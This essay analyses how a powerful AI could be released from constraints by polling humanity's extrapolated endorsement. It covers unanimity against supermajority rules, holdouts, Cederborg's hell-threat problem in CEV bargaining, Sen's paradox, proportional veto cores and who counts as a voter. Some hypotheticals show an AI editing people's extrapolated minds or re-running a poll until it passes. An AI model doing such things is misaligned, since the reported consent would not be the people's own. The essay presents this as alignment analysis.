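A refusal can keep a group from agreeing too early. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) had 288 students bargain in groups of three over a sum of 24. In some versions, the sum had an even chance of being larger in any later round (48 or 96, depending on the version), but each failure to agree carried a one-in-five risk that the game would end with nothing. In theory, a group that needs unanimity should wait if the larger sum is more than 1.5 times the smaller one. Under majority rule, the group should settle at once unless the larger sum is at least 2.25 times the smaller, because a member with a good offer now may get nothing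 later and so accepts it.

Unanimous groups did at least as well as majority groups in every version of the experiment, and much better when waiting was worth a lot. A single member's refusal prevented nearly half of the mistaken agreements when the sum might double, and more than three quarters when it might quadruple. In a later version of the paper, Agranov and colleagues say the majority groups departed from theory because they shared more equally, which made people less afraid of being excluded later.

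These results are relevant to any release that people could postpone. If the AI will understand artificial minds much better in ten years, one person who refuses to lift the ban today may benefit the other 99, whatever her motives.

### Warsaw and Philadelphia

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth required something close to unanimity in its parliament, the Sejm. Under the liberum veto, any deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Władysław Siciński used the veto in 1652 to stop the Sejm from extending its session, and other deputies made it common over the following century. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Great nobles and foreign governments paid deputies to break up sessions. The deputies' price therefore came from people who wanted the parliament to fail, whereas Nora's came from people who wanted the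 proposal to pass. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 1791, and four years later Poland's neighbours divided what remained of the country.

The United States had a milder version. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state legislature to approve an amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to charge a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts, but Rhode Island refused. A revised plan of 1783 failed because New York attached conditions that Congress would not accept. New York stood to lose a good income from duties at its own port, so its objection was at least partly sincere. On Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the other states could have compensated it, but no such bargain emerged. Maryland had gained more by holding out. It did not ratify the Articles until 1781, after Virginia had offered to give up its claims to land north-west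 of the Ohio River.

The 1787 Philadelphia convention avoided a repeat of this by letting the new Constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. In *The Federalist* 22, Alexander Hamilton complained that a minority veto tends "to subject the sense of the greater number to that of the lesser", a passage that Agranov and colleagues quote as the classic statement of the case against unanimity. Rhode Island, which sent no delegates to Philadelphia, could no longer stop the others, and it joined in 1790. But the Constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Nobody could opt out of the release of a powerful AI from a constraint, so a 70 per cent threshold for such a release would be harder to justify than the nine-state rule.

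### What an accurate reading leaves in place

An AI that could read everyone's true valuation would know that the release costs Nora 1, so she would gain nothing by claiming to need 500. Mailath and Postlewaite's result would not apply, because it depends on people having private valuations they can lie about.

That still doesn't produce unanimity. If the AI asks whether Nora's extrapolated volition favours the release as it stands, the true answer is no, because she loses by it. The AI would have to add a payment of slightly more than 1 and ask again. Her answer depends on what the AI is estimating. If it estimates whether she would be better off with the release and the payment than under the constraint, she endorses the release. If it estimates how she would choose to answer, she may refuse and wait for more. Many of Miller and Vanberg's students refused even though they knew exactly how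 much money was available and what each of them stood to get.

A commitment that Nora makes before the poll would also survive. She could sign a contract to give away 600 of her own money if the release goes ahead and she receives less than 500 for it. An offer of 2 would leave her 599 worse off, and the AI would correctly find that she objects to it. A designer could tell the AI to ignore contracts that people sign after a certain date. But people also bind themselves for good reasons, as when they take vows in a religious order, so the AI would have to judge which promises were bargaining tactics.

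A holdout can also extract concessions more slowly, by changing what she wants. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2015) studied games in which each player receives a "disagreement value" if the talks break down. Under unanimity, a player's expected payoff always rises with her disagreement value. Under any weaker rule, her expected payoff either falls steadily as her disagreement value increases, or rises at first and then falls. Their experiments with groups of three supported both predictions.

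Someone content with a constraint is in much the same position as a player with a high disagreement value. Suppose Nora makes herself hate the release, so that it really costs her 101. The surplus falls to 889, an equal split leaves everyone 8.89 better off, and her payment rises from 10.89 to 109.89. Her gain is slightly smaller than before by her new standards, but it is 108.89 by her old ones. A movement that wanted concessions could raise its children to feel this way, and they would all be sincere when polled.

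Extrapolation might undo some of this. Arbital gives the example of someone who believes he campaigns against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. Nora might also give up her loathing if she saw how she had acquired it. But people often keep convictions they first adopted for poor reasons, and after twenty years she might be glad of hers. Exposing motives doesn't help against people who sincerely want others harmed, because they mean their threats.

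The extrapolated person might also do the bargaining herself. She knows everything the AI knows, including that it is computing her answer and what it will do with each answer she might give. If she works out that refusing anything below 500 would lead the AI to offer 500, she has a reason to refuse. The living Nora may be easygoing and would have settled for 2, but her extrapolated self is probably a much better negotiator. With a hundred people like that, the demands could exceed the surplus again, and the AI would have recreated the bargaining it was supposed to replace.

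### Deleting the strategy

Arbital suggests a remedy when it describes a check that a project's contributors would run on everyone else's extrapolated volition. If an extrapolated person worries about being checked, the AI deletes the worry and extrapolates her without it. Otherwise the check could shape the result merely because people expected it. The article calls this effect "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works out best, taking into account that others may predict it.

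The AI would also edit the contributors' extrapolation to remove any thought that a fallback plan, or a fresh start after a failure, might turn out better. The contributors' job is to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they could compare it with the alternatives, they might reject an acceptable result to get one they liked more.

Arbital does not apply the idea to release polls, but it can easily be applied to them. The AI would offer Nora the release with a payment of 2 and delete any thought that refusing might bring a better offer. She would then accept, because the edited poll makes every offer final. Somebody who believes it is wrong to create new minds would still refuse, because her reason does not depend on later offers. The deletion therefore separates holdouts from sincere objectors, which ordinary politics can rarely do.

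Deciding which thoughts count as strategic is much harder. Suppose an extrapolated person thinks the ban should stay for another ten years because a later release would be safer. She is comparing this proposal with a future one, a kind of comparison that Arbital removes from the contributors' judgement. But that comparison may also be the best reason for keeping the ban, and single refusals of that kind kept the San Diego students from settling too early. Someone else may object that one release will make the next one easier. This is a prediction about consequences, so a designer who excludes it to prevent strategic refusals also excludes an argument against the release.

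A further objection, inferred here rather than raised by Arbital, is that the result is no longer the person's own judgement. Extrapolation is supposed to add to what she knows, but the deletion makes her know less, or care less about what she knows, just where it would affect her answer. A trade unionist may turn down an offer that suits her because her colleagues will get a worse one if she accepts. If the AI deletes that thought, it will report an endorsement that she would disown. This matters most under unanimity, whose main attraction is that nobody has to live with a decision they did not accept.

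A defender could reply that people have always designed voting procedures to keep bargaining out of the count. A secret ballot, for instance, makes it pointless to buy a vote because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. But the secret ballot changes the voter's situation without altering her mind. The AI could do something similar by committing itself to a single offer, set by a formula that ignores how it expects anyone to respond. Nora would then gain nothing by refusing, and the AI would not need to delete anything. This seems better than editing people, provided they believe the commitment. An extrapolated Nora will doubt that anyone would walk away from 989, and her doubt will be justified if the AI repeats the poll every day until it succeeds.

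### Paying for consent

Paying Nora seems an obvious solution in this example. The AI takes slightly more than 0.01 from each of the 99 and gives her slightly more than 1. The payment uses about a thousandth of the benefit, and everybody gains, so it meets the Pareto criterion that Buchanan and Tullock relied on.

But a payment that matches each person's loss gives people a reason to cultivate larger losses. A flat payment avoids this because its size doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. If the gain from the release were money, the AI could give each of the 100 people an equal share of the 990, or 9.90. Nora would then be 8.90 better off after subtracting her loss of 1. However, a flat payment isn't enough for anyone who loses more than 9.90, and it is impossible if the gain can't be transferred, as with the company of new minds.

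Releasing the AI in stages might also lower the price a holdout could demand. *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes two people who trade a little at a time. Each exchange leaves less to gain from the next one, and so less reason to bargain hard over it. The AI could ask to create a thousand minds before it asks to create a million. Someone who refused at one stage would be blocking a smaller gain, although she would have more chances to refuse.

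Neither payments nor stages would win over a sincere objector who sees the money as a bribe, as a patriotic Pole would have seen the money foreign governments paid to deputies. Payments therefore work best on people who object only mildly, and under unanimity one person who objects strongly is enough to keep the constraint.

A designer could also separate compensation from consent. When a government takes land for a railway, it normally has to pay the owner a fair price, but the owner cannot refuse to sell. A release could similarly require 95 per cent endorsement and oblige the AI to compensate everyone fully for any loss it causes, including people who objected. Nora would receive her 1 and could not demand 500. Buchanan and Tullock did not include this rule in their model, and their doubts about measuring other people's losses apply to it. But the AI also estimates everyone's endorsement,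 so people who distrust its estimates have as much reason to distrust a unanimous result. More importantly, compulsory compensation cannot help people whose losses no payment would make good, and they have the best claim to a veto.

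## Should a minority be able to veto the release?

A veto is the obvious way to protect people whose losses no payment could compensate, and any threshold above one half already gives a veto to a large enough minority. How large that minority should be depends on what a majority might do if it couldn't be blocked and how a minority might use its veto.

### Eighty against twenty

Yudkowsky considered the first danger in 2004, imagining that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice when an AI extrapolated them. The other 80 per cent would not vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, including to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. Only the 20 per cent who care about fairness would lose by this, so it would pass. The 80 per cent might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20 per cent,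 or make sure they grew up selfish too.

The torture example amounts to lifting the ban on new minds with 80 per cent support. That is enough support under a three-quarters rule but not under a 90 per cent rule. In Arbital's later version of the problem, however, the selfish majority is 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky called the outcome "a real possibility" but declined to add a safeguard against it. He argued that any safeguard would complicate the procedure, making a mistake more likely, and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He also saw no point in consulting humankind if the programmers kept adjusting the procedure until it gave the answer they thought right.

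Christian Rovner, who argued with Yudkowsky about inalienable rights, wrote that this made him very uncomfortable, though he couldn't say why. Yudkowsky thought the discomfort came from Rovner's belief in such rights, and saw no way to remove it that didn't amount to "taking over the world". He said that al-Qaeda's programmers would tell him he was doing that if he began writing a bill of rights.

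Yudkowsky was referring to a thought experiment from earlier in the paper. Some unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The advice has to be general enough to rescue him from errors he can't see, and the programmers should follow it too, since they may also be making errors. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give the programmers, and tried to follow it himself. A list of rights fails this test because the programmers' list would differ from his.

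A threshold does better on the test, although Yudkowsky did not apply the test to thresholds. A 95 per cent rule favours no religion or moral theory, and each side could sincerely recommend it to the other. But the rule protects whatever constraints the programmers wrote first. If al-Qaeda's programmers began with a constraint that kept women subordinate to men, just over 5 per cent of humankind could preserve it.

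Rovner eventually narrowed his complaint to the coercion of particular individuals. Yudkowsky replied that he had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest contact without consent, but was no longer sure. To guard against a truly awful outcome, he relied on the Last Judge and on the programmers' freedom to abandon the project. The programmers could then try a different starting point, such as an imaginary civilisation of people from the "99% niceness bracket". This seems more drastic than a minority veto, because it replaces the selfish voters instead of letting the others stop them.

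### A hell that one person in a hundred wants

A minority can also use its power to hurt people. Thomas Cederborg explains how in the LessWrong post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He criticises a version of CEV in which each person's extrapolated delegate bargains with the others in a parliament over which successor AI to build. The idea of a parliament came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2009 for a single person unsure which ethical theory is right.

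The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, although the AI never holds one. A group with 1 per cent of the delegates then behaves as though it had a 1 per cent chance of getting exactly what it wants, which gives small groups some influence. Without this rule, as Cederborg says, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Trouble arises when somebody wants to hurt the others. One reader of the post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −4. If the talks fail, there is a 0.8 chance that one of the four decides and everyone gets cake, and a 0.2 chance that the sadist decides and the four are spanked. Each of the four can therefore expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. This is their disagreement point, the outcome from which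 they measure any gain, so they would give up all the cake to avoid being spanked.

In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky works through the same problem for all of humankind. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent, their disagreement point is

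0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

A worthless future, valued at 0, is slightly better than that. The 99 per cent would therefore let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources however they liked, as long as they did not build the hell.

This depends on misery being easier to produce than happiness. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the disagreement point would be 0.98, and the 1 per cent could demand only about a fiftieth of the future's value. But Cederborg argues that a threat can be as bad as anything a very clever AI can think of. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the disagreement point would fall to −99.01, and the majority would accept a guaranteed punishment almost as bad as Yudkowsky's hell.

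In Cederborg's story, a tiny group of fanatics believes that everybody else is a heretic who deserves to suffer. They are not bluffing, as strategic holdouts would be. They would trade a small chance of inflicting the worst possible punishment for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one, and the heretics agree because they fear the worst one. In the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that he will care about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

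Yudkowsky accepted the argument as "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, point out that the flaw went unnoticed for years. They attribute this to the move from one person's moral uncertainty to a whole population. Someone who divides her confidence among several ethical theories is unlikely to include one that requires the other theories to suffer, but among billions of people, some will want others to suffer.

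### A refusal and a threat

The parliament is dangerous because a delegate who refuses a deal leaves a chance of hell, whereas someone who refuses a release only keeps the constraint. Suppose everyone except one fanatic values the present at 0 and a good release at 1. Under unanimity, the fanatic can deny them the 1, and if he is allowed to bargain, he can demand nearly all of it. But he can't push anyone below 0, however much he hates them and however inventive the AI is, because they would rather keep the constraint than accept such a deal.

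It is much less reassuring if the present is terrible. Suppose a constraint forbids the AI to release engineered organisms, and a plague breaks out that only an engineered organism can stop. If leaving the plague alone is worth −100 to everyone else, a single fanatic who would rather die than see them saved could demand terms that leave them only slightly better off than that, without having done anything to cause the plague. In Yudkowsky's example, 1 per cent of humankind could bring the rest down only to −0.01.

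The harm may also fall on beings who have no vote. Suppose the AI is barred from inspecting private computers, and some owners are torturing simulated people on theirs. Under unanimity, any one of those owners could veto the release that the majority needs to stop the torture.

Before giving anyone a veto, a designer should ask how much harm keeping the constraint would do and whether that harm is likely to grow. Suspending the veto in emergencies would tempt a majority to declare emergencies. It seems safer to write an exception into the constraint at the start, such as allowing engineered organisms against a disease that has killed a million people. The AI would still have to judge when the exception applied, but nobody could use the disease to extort other concessions.

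### Ignoring some wishes about other people

Cederborg suggests a modified parliament in which the AI considers a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' delegates could still ask for things for themselves, but not for the punishment of heretics. If the fanatics' remaining wishes are worth 0 to everybody else, the disagreement point in Yudkowsky's example rises from −0.01 to 0.99.

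Cederborg draws a much broader conclusion from this. If an AI does what a group of billions wants, the other members decide which wishes about Steve it will act on, and Steve has no meaningful say. He thinks Steve should therefore oppose any such AI, including every version of CEV. His objection would also apply to a release poll with a 95 per cent threshold. Requiring unanimity would only partly answer it, because Steve could veto a release that would hurt him but could not remove a constraint that was hurting him.

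To apply Cederborg's rule to a release poll, the AI would have to find out why people gave their answers. It would discard the answers of people who support the release because it would hurt Steve, and of people who oppose it because the constraint hurts him.

Concern is hard to define. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls believes he is acting for their good. Extrapolation might correct his beliefs about the afterlife, but some people would still disagree about what is good for a person even after learning all the facts. Cederborg replies that almost any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat in his example. He is probably right about people who want others to suffer for its own sake.

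The rule also protects only the people whom the AI extrapolates. The innocent beings in Yudkowsky's scenario do not exist yet, so the 80 per cent could still vote to allow their torture. A designer might extend the rule to future minds, so that a wish to create servants would count only if the servants would approve, but somebody could then design servants who would approve.

The rule also doesn't protect Steve from people who are indifferent to him. If they want the release for its benefits and don't care that it will ruin his life, the AI would count their wish because it isn't about Steve.

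### The prude and the lewd

Cederborg's rule works somewhat like a right, since it gives each person control over some decisions about themselves. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that such rights can conflict with unanimity. Sen objected that majority decisions are illiberal. He thought you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly even if most people want you on your back. He showed that, for some combinations of preferences, a society can't both give at least two people the final say on one such personal matter each and follow every preference that everyone shares.

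His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to. If each man may choose between reading the book himself and having nobody read it, Lewd chooses to read it and Prude chooses not to, so Lewd gets the book. Yet both men would rather Prude had it. Econlib describes the result as a cycle, because whichever outcome society chooses, its principles favour another.

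Cederborg's rule can break this cycle. If each man's wish about the other is meddling, the AI ignores both wishes. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd gets it. But the AI has overridden a preference that both men share. In a release poll, it might also refuse a release that everyone endorses, because some people have reasons it has to ignore. That is a good result if those people want to hurt somebody, but it seems overbearing if they have only made an odd bargain among themselves.

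The approval condition can make the bargain possible. Prude could let the AI consider Lewd's wish that Prude read the book, on condition that Lewd lets the AI consider Prude's wish that Lewd not read it. Both would gain, so their extrapolated selves would probably agree, and Prude would get the book.

The harder case is a Prude who sincerely believes that the book would corrupt Lewd. His wish then expresses concern for Lewd, so the AI considers it whether or not Lewd approves. Cederborg's rule therefore protects people much better from malice than from well-meant interference. To protect them from both, a designer would have to require the affected person's approval in every case. Nobody could then object to a release on Steve's behalf unless Steve would welcome the objection.

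Buchanan later joined the debate about Sen's theorem, as Erasmo records in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*. One reply to Sen is to seek unanimous agreement on a code of rights, but not on each later exercise of a right. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's picture of people choosing rules before they know their own interests. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a Prude or a Lewd might accept Cederborg's rule, even though it would sometimes stop her from getting something everyone wanted.

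Modelling each person's point of view more faithfully would not remove the conflict between rights and unanimity. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the two can still clash when each person can understand and describe the same events differently.

### Letting strong objections count for more

An AI could consider how strongly people object instead of why. Strength of feeling was part of Yudkowsky's original idea of coherence, but comparing it between people requires a common scale. Bostrom's parliament suggests one. As Arbital describes it, each delegate has limited influence and can use much of it on a decision that greatly concerns them.

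Suppose there are 50 constraints and each person has 100 points to divide among them. The 93 people who would lift the ban on new minds care equally about all 50, so each puts 2 points on lifting it, for a total of 186. The 4 objectors put all their points on keeping it, for a total of 400, so the ban stays. Even two objectors would have been enough. But the objectors then have no points left for the other 49 constraints, so a small group can block a change it cares about deeply, but not every change.

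Variance normalisation gives a different answer. It rescales each person's preferences so that everyone's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. If we treat the 50 constraints as separate yes-or-no questions whose importance adds up, someone who cares about only one of them counts about 7 times (√50) as much on it as someone who cares equally about all 50. Under the points system, she counted 50 times as much. It would now take 14 single-minded objectors to outweigh the 93. If the AI normalised people's preferences over the ban alone, everyone with a view would count equally, and the result would be majority rule.

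The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of threshold. Variance normalisation does not distinguish care from hatred. It gives a man who thinks only about ruining his neighbour the same extra weight as a woman who thinks only about protecting new minds from suffering. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that variance normalisation has a problem when an AI uses it to compare people that does not arise when a person uses it to compare ethical theories.

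A designer could reduce the danger by counting strength of feeling only for objections. A hateful objector could then at most keep a constraint in place, which is tolerable if the constraint is harmless. But someone who desperately needed the release, such as a patient waiting for a treatment the constraint forbids, would count no more than someone mildly in favour.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

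A group's veto power could also grow with its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) is about how to choose a statement that expresses the common ground of a divided group. An existing AI tool, the Habermas machine, generates possible statements and selects one with a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues instead recommend the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin defined in 1981.

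A coalition with a share t of the electorate can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − t of all the options. The proportional veto core contains the options that no coalition can block. In Chooi and colleagues' example, a coalition of 30 per cent can block a statement if its members all rank 70 per cent of the alternatives above it, though the definition strictly requires more than 70 per cent. With ten options, its members would all have to prefer the same eight to the one they block, so they could block at most the two they like least.

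To find an option in the core, one can start with one more option than there are voters and let each voter in turn strike out the remaining option she likes least. No coalition can block the option that is left. Each member struck out something she liked even less, so the options that all the members prefer to the survivor must be among those they did not strike out, and there are too few of these to block it. The core thus always contains at least one option when the number of options is finite. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Moulin also showed that no other rule of this kind guarantees a smaller core.

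Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements for each topic. Each rule used data from only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. For each winning statement, they calculated what share of voters they would have to disregard in every coalition so that no coalition could block it. On abortion, the average was 0.1 per cent for a rule based on vetoes, 1.1 per cent for the Habermas machine's rule, and 8.7 per cent for choosing the statement that the most voters ranked first. It was 6.1 per cent for a statement picked at random.

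They also asked a language model to write the compromise. The figure was 28 per cent when all the simulated voters were conservatives and the model knew only that the topic was abortion. It was still 11 per cent when the model had descriptions of a sample of the voters. A language model also simulated the voters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would react. But it suggests that an AI should not assume that everyone it models would accept its idea of a reasonable compromise.

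### When the only options are "keep" and "release"

A release poll has just two options. If each makes up half of the total, the proportional veto core is simple majority rule. Where t is the share of the electorate that prefers "keep", those people can block "release" when ½ > 1 − t, that is, when they are more than half of the electorate. The people who prefer "release" can block "keep" on the same terms. A minority of 20 per cent, or even 49 per cent, therefore has no protection. This agrees with a general result that *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) attributes to Moulin. With m options and n voters, the core excludes any option that more than n/m voters rank last.

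However, Kızılkaya and Kempe extended the definition to options with unequal weights, as *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) recounts. A coalition can then block an option if the total weight of the options it prefers is more than 1 − t, where t is the coalition's share of the electorate. These papers do not discuss constraints on an AI, but the rule can be applied to them. If "keep" has a weight of 0.95 and "release" has a weight of 0.05, objectors can block the release if they are more than 1 − 0.95, or 5 per cent, of the electorate. Endorsers can block "keep" if they are more than 1 − 0.05, or 95 per cent, so the threshold for release is 95 per cent.

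| Weight of "keep" | Objectors needed to block the release | Endorsers needed to remove the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 50 per cent | more than 50 per cent |
| 0.8 | more than 20 per cent | more than 80 per cent |
| 0.95 | more than 5 per cent | more than 95 per cent |
| 0.995, with 100 people | one person | everyone |

With "keep" at 0.95, the 4 objectors among our hundred people are too few to block the release, and the 93 endorsers are too few to remove the constraint. Because the other 3 people have no determinate answer, both options remain open, and the designer needs another rule to choose between them.

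Choosing the weight of "keep" is equivalent to choosing the threshold, so a designer can't derive the threshold from the theory. Chooi and colleagues say the weights must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They also suggest basing them on how much people value each option, with each person dividing one unit of value among the options.

That would give an intense minority little protection in a release poll. Let s be the share of people who endorse the release. Each of them gives "keep" less than half a unit, and each objector gives it at most one, so "keep" weighs less than s/2 + (1 − s), or 1 − s/2. The objectors can block the release only if "keep" weighs more than s, which is impossible once s reaches two thirds, however strongly they object.

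The proportional veto core becomes more useful when the AI offers several versions of a release. The versions might differ in how many minds the AI could create and what rights those minds would have. If there were ten equally weighted options, including the ban, 30 people out of 100 could block the two they all liked least without keeping the ban in place for everyone. A group of 4 could block an option only if there were at least 26 options.

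But whoever drafts the options can abuse this. Suppose she lists "keep" alongside 19 almost identical versions of "release" and gives all 20 options equal weight. The 19 versions together weigh 0.95, and anyone who favours release prefers all of them to the ban. A little over 5 per cent of the electorate could therefore block "keep", while a group that preferred only the ban to a version of "release" would need more than 95 per cent to block that version. To prevent this, a designer can fix the weight of "keep" at 0.95 before anyone drafts a version and let all the versions share the other 0.05. Any group of more than 5 per cent who prefer the ban to a particular version can then block that version.

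Even with fixed weights, a proportional veto protects people only if they have enough allies. If a release would ruin the lives of a thousand people out of 8.2 billion and nobody else objected, they could block it only if "keep" had a weight of about 0.9999999 or more. Cederborg's rule would not help them either if everyone else wanted the release for its benefits and wished them no harm. To protect so few people, a designer would need something very close to unanimity, or a separate veto for anyone the release would gravely harm.

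## Whose extrapolated endorsement counts?

The same release can pass or fail a 95 per cent rule depending on whom the AI counts. A designer therefore has to choose an electorate as well as a threshold, before there is an electorate to consult. The best-known answer is to count every living human.

### Everyone now alive

Arbital would include infants, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any people frozen after death (cryonics patients) who could be revived. None of them can support or oppose the project today, but they will have to live in the future the AI shapes, so the article describes ignoring them as unkind. It adds that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and that including all living people is a simple rule.

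The proposal on Arbital leaves out other mammals, partly because including them might be a mistake that nobody could undo. If humans ought to care about mammals, or even give them a vote, extrapolated humans will work that out and can add them. Extrapolated animals might also want appalling things, such as a world in which they outvote humankind and rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Intelligent aliens might have wishes as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's.

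The dead are harder to exclude, because their wishes would be familiar and some of them helped to start the project. The article mentions the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on superintelligence, and the physicist Leo Szilard. It still leaves out the dead, because the living are everyone in the current political process, and a supermajority of the living can add Szilard later if that seems just. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever been born, and about 7 per cent of them are alive now. If the AI counted everyone ever born, a release that every living person favoured would start with about 7 per cent support.

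Yudkowsky had proposed much the same in 2004. His electorate would begin as "humanity's billions as they exist today", and a majority of extrapolated volitions could then extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The reasoning resembles that behind his one-way hatch. A small electorate can vote to grow, but if other mammals held most of the votes, humans could not remove them without their agreement.

Arbital admits that its first two arguments against including mammals prove too much. The project's contributors could equally say that they might be wrong to include the rest of humankind, and that other people's volitions might contain some horror. To justify including other people but not animals, the article points out that animals do not sponsor the project, permit it, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. But infants don't do these things either, and the article includes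 them out of kindness, which would also be a reason to include at least some animals. Its remaining defence is that a vegan can use some of her own influence to protect animals, and should have to, because other people don't share her view. That works in a parliament where delegates trade influence across many decisions, but not in a yes-or-no poll on one constraint, where she has a single vote and nothing to trade.

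### Is this where people would naturally agree to stop?

Arbital calls the group of all living people a Schelling point, meaning a solution that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's. She can't win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn unless they expect her volition to match theirs more closely than Bob's does, and then they may as well include everybody. The article compares people in this position to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but could agree to give an AI the same rules of evidence, which is easier while nobody knows the answer.

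A commenter on the article replied that no such boundary is a strong Schelling point. A rich person might argue that votes should reflect people's present influence, and a traditionalist might argue that everyone who has ever lived should count equally. Someone with many children might want to include future generations. Others would include every creature that an AI can plausibly extrapolate. The commenter called these "a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives".

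Yudkowsky's test for self-serving proposals was to delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. Someone who thinks he should own the world would then have no general policy to recommend. But the commenter's examples all pass this test, including "Weight people by their influence", which names nobody and still favors the rich.

The commenter also objects that equal votes would encourage conflict. If the aim is to get people to cooperate, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal votes would instead give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to do so. An investor who could stop the project today would have one vote in 8.2 billion. In a brief reply in the same thread, someone doubted that the article's later additions would satisfy the commenter.

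This objection is strong against Arbital's plan for launching an AI. It is weaker against equal votes in a release poll, because by then the AI is running and investors have much less power to obstruct it. Weighting people by their power to obstruct would also give infants and uncontacted tribes no weight.

### Voting on who may vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any AI that follows society's views into three choices: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them). In a release poll, choosing the electorate settles standing, extrapolation is a method of measurement, and the threshold is a rule of aggregation.

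Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that designers can't leave the AI to figure out who has standing, because any process for doing so has to begin with somebody's views. He compares this to what democratic theorists call the boundary problem, which is that a vote can't settle who may take part in it, since different voters might have decided differently.

For example, suppose there are 80 humans and 40 digital minds, and the question is whether digital minds should vote. All the digital minds say yes, along with 24 of the humans. If only humans vote, the proposal fails 56 to 24. If everyone votes, it passes 64 to 56. Each result supports the electorate that produced it, and no further vote can show which electorate was the right one to start with.

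Yudkowsky accepted something like this. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. Baum is less relaxed about it, arguing that designers, who often turn to society's views to avoid imposing their own or having to think about ethics, can't avoid either. They also can't simply pick the electorate that gives the best results, because they would need a view of what is best before consulting anybody.

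An electorate can sometimes correct its own exclusions. As Baum points out, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. How soon this happens depends on the threshold. Swiss men rejected votes for women by about two to one in a 1959 referendum, and in 1971 about 66 per cent of them accepted. A three-quarters rule would have kept women out for longer, and a rule requiring unanimity among men might have kept them out for ever. A designer who starts with a small electorate because it can grow later should therefore make sure that the threshold for admitting new members allows it to grow. This favours Yudkowsky's majority for admitting new members over Arbital's supermajority, although a low threshold also makes it easier to pack the electorate with allies.

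Counting "all living humans" still requires deciding whether to exclude anyone. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals, and Baum asks whether an AI should likewise ignore murderers and psychopaths. He warns that ideas about madness have changed so much that today's may be wrong. Children under 15 are about a quarter of humankind, and countries exclude them from elections because they can't yet make reasoned judgments. That reason is weaker when the AI extrapolates everyone's views, but the AI has to extrapolate much further from a child than from an adult, and for an infant it may find no definite answer. About 130 million babies are born each year, roughly 1.6 per cent of humankind. If the AI counted everyone under the age of one as a refusal, they would account for nearly a third of the refusals that a 95 per cent rule allows.

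### Forty new supporters

In the running example, 93 of the 100 people would lift the ban on new minds, too few for a 95 per cent rule if the 3 without a settled answer count as refusals. Adding 40 people who would all lift the ban raises support to 133 out of 140, exactly 95 per cent, so the ban is lifted even though none of the original 100 has changed their mind. Under unanimity, the newcomers make no difference because the 4 objectors still refuse.

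If E people out of N endorse a release and the threshold is t, the number of new supporters m that would carry it comes from setting (E + m)/(N + m) equal to t, which gives

m = (tN − E)/(1 − t).

For the 95 per cent rule, this is (95 − 93)/0.05 = 40. As t approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and m grows without limit.

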